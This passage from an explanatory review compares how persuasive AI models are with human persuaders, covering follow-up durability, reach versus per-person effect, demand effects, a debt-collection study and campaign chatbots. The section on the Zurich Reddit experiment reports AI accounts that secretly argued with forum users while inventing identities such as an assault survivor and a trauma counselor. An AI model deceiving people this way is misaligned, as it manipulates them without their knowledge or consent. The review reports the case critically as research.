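| Models' lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4) |

The models' effect was still larger, but most of the effect had faded for both groups. The models kept about 14% of their effect and the human persuaders about 5%. This difference doesn't establish that a model's influence fades more slowly, because if the human persuaders had also kept 14%, their remaining effect would have been about 1.0 percentage points, well within the confidence interval.

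The ten-month follow-up gives no sign that the models' effects faded faster than those of human persuaders. A faster decline would have been unsurprising, because older research on persuasion found that opinions tend to last longer when people have thought the arguments through, and a listener who receives 300 words within a second has little time to do that. The follow-up also makes it harder to dismiss the original results as listeners giving the answers they thought researchers wanted, since few people would remember those answers ten months later.

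The follow-up is weaker evidence than the main experiments because the researchers did not preregister it and it covers only the listeners who came back, at most about 69% of those in the policy experiments. Those who returned may be more interested in politics, or more conscientious, than those who did not. Listeners returned at the same rate whether they had talked to a model or a person, and the models' lead remained when the researchers adjusted for who had dropped out. These checks support the comparison between models and people more than they support the estimated size of the remaining effects, which could be different among listeners who did not return.

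Listeners from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The difference between the two was 1.4p (95% CI −2.2 to 5.0), compared with 14.7p on the day of the conversation. Save the Children keeps the original donations whether or not the donors stay persuaded. A fading effect therefore matters less to someone who can ask for a donation or a signature at the end of the chat than to a campaign that needs people's votes months later.

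### Why some effects last longer

Earlier follow-ups covered shorter periods and had no human persuaders. In their study of 19 models, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted some listeners again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 1% would remain after five months. The later survey found that 14% remained, which suggests that opinions fall back quickly at first and more slowly afterwards, although the two studies used different models and issues.

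The results for conspiracy beliefs seem to be different. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. The study had 2,190 participants. Belief fell by 20% on average, and the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months" (article quoted by Nieman Lab). What participants said they intended to do about conspiracies also changed, but these survey answers don't show whether they acted differently.

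The subject could explain the difference. A conspiracy theory makes factual claims, and someone who learns that a key piece of evidence is false may have no reason to believe the theory again. An opinion about the pension age also depends on values and competing interests, and people keep hearing arguments on both sides in the news. The shorter interval may matter too, since a two-month follow-up can't show how much of the effect would remain after ten months. The conspiracy-theory study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether a change in belief brought about by a person would have lasted as long.

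*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 participants in which conversations with an AI increased people's willingness to accept that they might be wrong. The gain was the same after 14 days as on the first day. The AI encouraged reflection and did not argue for a position, so the result may not apply to persuasion.

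### One conversation or many

After a single conversation about policy, a model's lead of 5.6 points over human persuaders on a 100-point scale could matter to a campaign if people vote the next day. After most of a year, the lead is 1.5 points, and many listeners could shift by that much without changing their vote.

People who use chatbots regularly could have the same argument many times, with unknown effects. Suppose each conversation raises support for a position by 10 points and listeners keep 40% of their total gain from one month to the next. With one conversation a month, support would eventually reach about 17 points above its starting level after each conversation and fall to about 7 before the next. If each conversation only restored what the listener had lost, support would never rise more than 10 points above its starting level. The actual effect could be smaller still, because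 a second conversation may repeat arguments from the first.

The policy experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, because no listener discussed the same issue twice within one experiment. The decline in Claude's lead during the quiz is also weak evidence, because it happened within half an hour and Claude was arguing for wrong answers about half the time. Over months, a listener could also come to know and trust a human persuader, but none of these experiments gave that trust a chance to develop.

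## What do the laboratory conversations leave out?

Researchers pay the listeners in these experiments to take part in a text chat with a stranger, and nobody argues for the other side. Few attempts at persuasion outside the laboratory look like this. A missing feature biases the comparison between models and people only if it would affect one more than the other. If including it would weaken both equally, the effects would shrink but the same persuader would still be more effective.

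### Attention and choice

Listeners in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could leave after two turns, but the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed an engagement check scored by GPT-4, so the results come from people who paid at least some attention.

Paying listeners probably favours models, because their lead seems to depend on how much they write. At 294 words per reply, a model sends a listener about 1,900 words over a conversation, and an unpaid person reading on a phone might skim them or give up. But an unpaid listener might also leave while waiting a minute and a half for a human persuader's reply. In the 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, even paid listeners wrote little, with a median of 68 words over seven turns.

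People can also avoid a persuader altogether, and those who disagree have the most reason to. Models had their largest lead over human persuaders among people who initially opposed the position. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. If opponents seldom accept an invitation to chat, models would have a smaller lead in a campaign than in the experiments.

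Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish between receiving a political message and deciding whether to accept it. Most experiments test only the second step. To test the first, the researchers advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages.

### Exposure against persuasiveness

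In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025), who also worked on the experiments with experts, argues that researchers pay too much attention to the effect of a message on each person. A message's total effect is the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely ten times as persuasive as an average one. In the policy experiments, models were 2.7 times as persuasive as random laypeople, and the ratio was lower for every other group.

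An invented example shows how much reach can matter. A campaign wants to persuade a million voters, 1% of whom are willing to chat by text. Its canvassers have time to chat with 3,000 of these 10,000 people, while a model can chat with all of them. An advertisement reaches 600,000 people but shifts each by only half a point.

| Method (invented data) | People reached | Effect on each | Average effect across all million voters |
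|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassers | 3,000 | 8 pp | 0.024 pp |
| Model | 10,000 | 12 pp | 0.12 pp |
| Advertisement | 600,000 | 0.5 pp | 0.30 pp |

The advertisement has the largest total effect, although it is by far the least persuasive per person. Doubling the model's persuasiveness would raise its total effect to only 0.24 points, but getting 5% of voters to chat instead of 1% would raise it to 0.60.

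The example also illustrates the opposing argument, that models make it cheap to contact many people. The model's total is five times the canvassers', mostly because it can talk to more people. Even if it were only as persuasive as they are, its total would be more than three times theirs. Companies already sell this capacity to campaigns. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots that imitate candidates and hold text conversations with thousands of potential voters at once.

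Even with a cheap persuader, however, finding an audience can be expensive. When Chen and colleagues advertised the chatbot without offering payment, each conversation cost $3.68, of which about 5 cents went on running the model and the rest on advertising. A human persuader earning £12 an hour, the rate for random laypeople in the expert studies, would cost £2.80 for 14 minutes, which would only roughly double the total cost of a conversation. A model's cost advantage is far greater where people start the conversation themselves, as they do with a company's help desk or their own chatbot.

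Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison assumes that advertisements lose 99% of their survey effect in the real world, while the chatbot loses none. The figure for advertisements was the lowest estimate the researchers received from 12 academics and campaign practitioners. The median estimate was that advertisements would keep 14% of their effect, which would lower their cost to about $7 per persuaded voter and make them much cheaper than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge both assumptions. They also found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta.

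### Opposition

In an election, an opponent can respond, which would probably make any persuader less effective but might weaken models more than people. A model that makes 37 claims gives an opponent many chances to find a false one, and exposing it could discredit the rest. But an opponent with limited time can't answer all 37, so making so many claims might also protect the model. Llama 3.1 tied with experienced debaters, but those debates can't settle whether opposition weakens models more, because they tested only an older model.

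*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests a mild form of opposition, a general warning that some participants read before a model tried to change their views. Others read no warning, and in one study a third group also learned the particular model's motives. The paper concludes that such warnings help protect people against AI persuasion. Its participants talked only to models, so it can't show whether a similar warning would make a human canvasser less persuasive by as much.

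When a listener hears both sides, the difference between the persuaders' effects matters more than the size of either one. Suppose a model argues for a policy and a debater argues against it, and their separately measured effects add up. The model's 12.9 points and the debater's 8.3 points would leave a net shift of 4.6 points towards the model's side. Two equally persuasive models would cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that build the models, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

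### Relationships and voice

The persuaders and listeners were strangers, which removes one of people's main advantages. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from friends can be unusually effective, and that a model's lead over strangers may not extend to someone the listener knows and trusts. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which text messages to borrowers improved repayment only when they named the bank manager who had previously served the borrower. A model could easily write such a message, but its effect would still depend on the manager's relationship with the borrower.

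Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form attachments to them. A single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot would miss any such effect, so leaving out relationships could understate how persuasive models are as well as how persuasive people are. At present the omission probably favours models, since most people have friends, doctors or colleagues whose judgement they trust more than a chatbot's.

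Text also probably favours models. The elite debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. Hearing 294 words at a normal speaking pace takes about two minutes. Speech would therefore let human persuaders say more and remove much of the models' advantage in volume. It would also let people convey warmth and conviction through their voices.

Evidence is mixed on whether voice and presence make people much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same kind of message in text. They also cite an experiment in which attentive, non-judgmental listening added nothing to the effect of video conversations. Choi and colleagues cite a study of late borrowers in which phone calls from bank agents worked better than letters, and agents with likeable voices did especially well. None of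 these studies compared people with current models.

### Tools, time limits and assigned positions

Human persuaders in the expert studies couldn't paste text, and they couldn't type while waiting for the listener to respond, so they had to write every message from scratch after the response arrived. These rules partly explain why the debaters took 95 seconds per reply. A campaign volunteer can keep a file of prepared answers and send one in seconds.

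These restrictions favour models. Their lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited how fast and how much the models could write, so giving people a way to send more text faster might also close some of the gap. Researchers could test this by letting debaters write arguments in advance and paste them into the conversation. The debaters would have to write the arguments themselves, because if they pasted a chatbot's answers, the experiment would partly be comparing models with models.

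Time limits also favor whoever writes fastest, and both the quiz and the GPT-4 debates had tight ones. Hackenburg and colleagues set no overall limit, but their platform ended a conversation if either party was inactive for four minutes. Someone replying to an email or a forum post can look up sources and rewrite a weak paragraph. This would improve a person's argument more than a model's, because the model already gives a good answer within a second.

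People usually argue for things they believe, and assigning them a position takes away their conviction and some of their knowledge. This probably explains little of the models' advantage, because models also outperformed people who held the view they argued for, debaters who had chosen their positions, and canvassers raising money for a familiar charity. But nobody in these experiments argued for a cause they had devoted years of their life to.

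### Online panels and demand effects

Panel members have signed up to read and type on a screen for money. They may tolerate long written messages better than other people, which would favour models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' lead held in listeners' first session, so it doesn't depend on listeners having learned what to expect from earlier partners. But studying panel members can't show how people who would never join a panel would respond. Including those people could change the comparison, for example if they distrust machines more than panel members do.

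Participants can give the answers they think the researcher wants, which is called a demand effect. Someone who has just read six messages in favour of raising the pension age can guess which way the researcher expects their rating to move. A control group that chats about a neutral topic gets no such hint, so subtracting its ratings does not remove this bias. The experiments could therefore overestimate how persuasive both models and people are.

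Demand effects, in which participants change their ratings to please the researcher, can't explain the gap in persuasiveness between models and people unless they are stronger after a conversation with a model. For example, if a model's arguments truly raised ratings by 8 points and a person's by 4, and the wish to please added 3 points to each, the measured effects would be 11 and 7. The difference would still be 4 points, although the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.6.

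A model that states dozens of facts in favour of a policy makes the purpose of the study more obvious than a person who makes a few casual remarks, and this could make the models' lead look larger than it is. But listeners may feel more pressure to agree with a human partner out of politeness, which would make the lead look smaller.

Several results make a large demand effect unlikely. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told listeners what a chatbot was trying to do, it became less persuasive. Listeners eager to please the researchers should have changed their views more once they knew the aim. In the donation experiment, agreeing cost listeners real money, though never more than £1, and Claude still raised more money than the canvassers did. Part of the models' lead on policy also remained months later, which is further evidence against a large demand effect.

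### Debt collection by phone

The Telegram experiment moved the conversation to an ordinary messaging app, but its participants still knew they were in a study. Borrowers who get a call from a debt collector haven't volunteered for a study, can hang up, and have to pay if they comply. Choi and colleagues studied such calls at a Chinese company that lends to consumers online, and found that people collected substantially more money than machines did.

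Each month the company randomly selected some newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). Human callers handled half of them throughout. Automated callers handled the rest from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and people took over on the sixth. By day five, the automated callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers, after adjusting for when payments arrived. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but did not fully close over the following year.

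Smaller debts stayed with the automated callers almost permanently. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below the 300-yuan limit with debts just above it, because borrowers on either side of the limit are nearly alike. In this comparison, the gap reached about 9 points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year.

The human callers' lead came only partly from phoning more often. Choi and colleagues also compared the first call each borrower answered, adjusting for the time of day. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise an automated caller they would pay, and 18 points less likely to pay that day. They also broke promises to the machine more often. The researchers suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine, and less ashamed of breaking one.

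Early contact with an automated caller seems to have damaged the company's relationship with its customers. Borrowers who first heard from one were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. Human callers were less effective at weekends or when they were new to the job, but starting with one of these weaker callers had no comparable long-term effect. However, even the weaker callers collected far more than the machines, so a person who performed as badly as a machine might have done the same damage.

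By the paper's description, however, the automated callers were not large language models. They recognized speech, sorted each reply into one of seven categories, such as a request for more time or a claim to have paid already, and answered from scripts in an obviously synthetic voice. If a reply fit none of the categories, they ended the call. The company introduced them in 2018 and began using the last version in the study in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

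The study is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would collect debts. The gap between the machines and people was still wide after five upgrades, but all six versions were the same older kind of system. The explanation based on promises is more relevant to current models, because a borrower may feel no obligation to a machine however well it talks. The policy experiments couldn't detect this weakness, because their listeners made no promises.

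The study also shows that AI callers' low cost can offset their weaker persuasion. After Choi and colleagues subtracted the human callers' salaries, the long-run difference between AI and human callers in the randomized experiment was no longer significant for the average debt. Human callers kept a small advantage when larger debts were given more weight.

### The Reddit experiment

A University of Zurich team tested current models on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used semi-automated accounts to answer posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view.

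*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its results, describes replies to 1,061 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of model-written reply. They later discarded posts that had disappeared, which left 478.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Models with inferred personal data about the poster | 18% (13% to 25%) |
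| Models with only the post | 17% (12% to 23%) |
| Model trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% (5% to 14%) |
| Ordinary users | 3% (2% to 3%) |

The researchers randomized only the type of model-written reply, so their conclusion that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people rests on a comparison with comments that ordinary users happened to write. Those users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. The models answered only posts that required no knowledge of events after 2023, and for each post the system generated 16 replies and used another model to choose the best. The models' accounts also invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a counselor for trauma victims and a Black critic of the Black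 Lives Matter movement. An honest commenter could not have cited relevant personal experience on every topic.

The missing posts may also bias the comparison, because people who found a discussion unconvincing may have been more likely to delete it. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Assuming the three groups were about equal in size, if none of the discarded posts would have produced a delta, the models' overall rate would fall to between 6% and 7%, still more than twice the human rate. Compared with individual users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, the models' replies based on personal data ranked in the 98th percentile. This makes lazy human comments a less likely explanation, but the differences in posts and invented identities remain.

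The comparison between the two main kinds of reply is sound because assignment was random. Personal data about the poster made almost no difference, which agrees with the small effect found in the largest study of personalization.

The experiment became a scandal when it was made public in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), critics objected that the users had not given informed consent. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and the researchers decided not to publish. The university said its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand but had no power to enforce them. The withdrawal was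 therefore a response to the experiment's ethics. No one had shown that the numbers were wrong, but outsiders can't check them properly without a full paper.

### Campaign texts

Campaigns have begun to use conversational models without waiting for such evidence. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a Democratic-aligned political group hired the company Convos for Wisconsin's Supreme Court election. Convos texted more than a million voters, hoping to start conversations with a chatbot trained on the candidate's statements. That number doesn't show how many voters changed their minds, or whether human volunteers would have done better.

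Research on ordinary campaign texts suggests that any effect chatbots have on voting could be small. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* describes a study in which text messages raised turnout in the 2018 US midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per thousand people. Those messages didn't involve a chatbot. A chatbot might have a larger effect on voters who reply, but its average effect also includes everyone who ignores the message.

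To compare a chatbot with volunteers in an election, researchers would have to assign voters at random to one or the other and then check official turnout records. If about half the voters normally turn out and the true difference is 0.25 percentage points in turnout, they would need more than 600,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need fewer if they used each person's past voting record. A mailing as large as the one in Wisconsin could come close to such a test if a campaign agreed to assign its voters at random.
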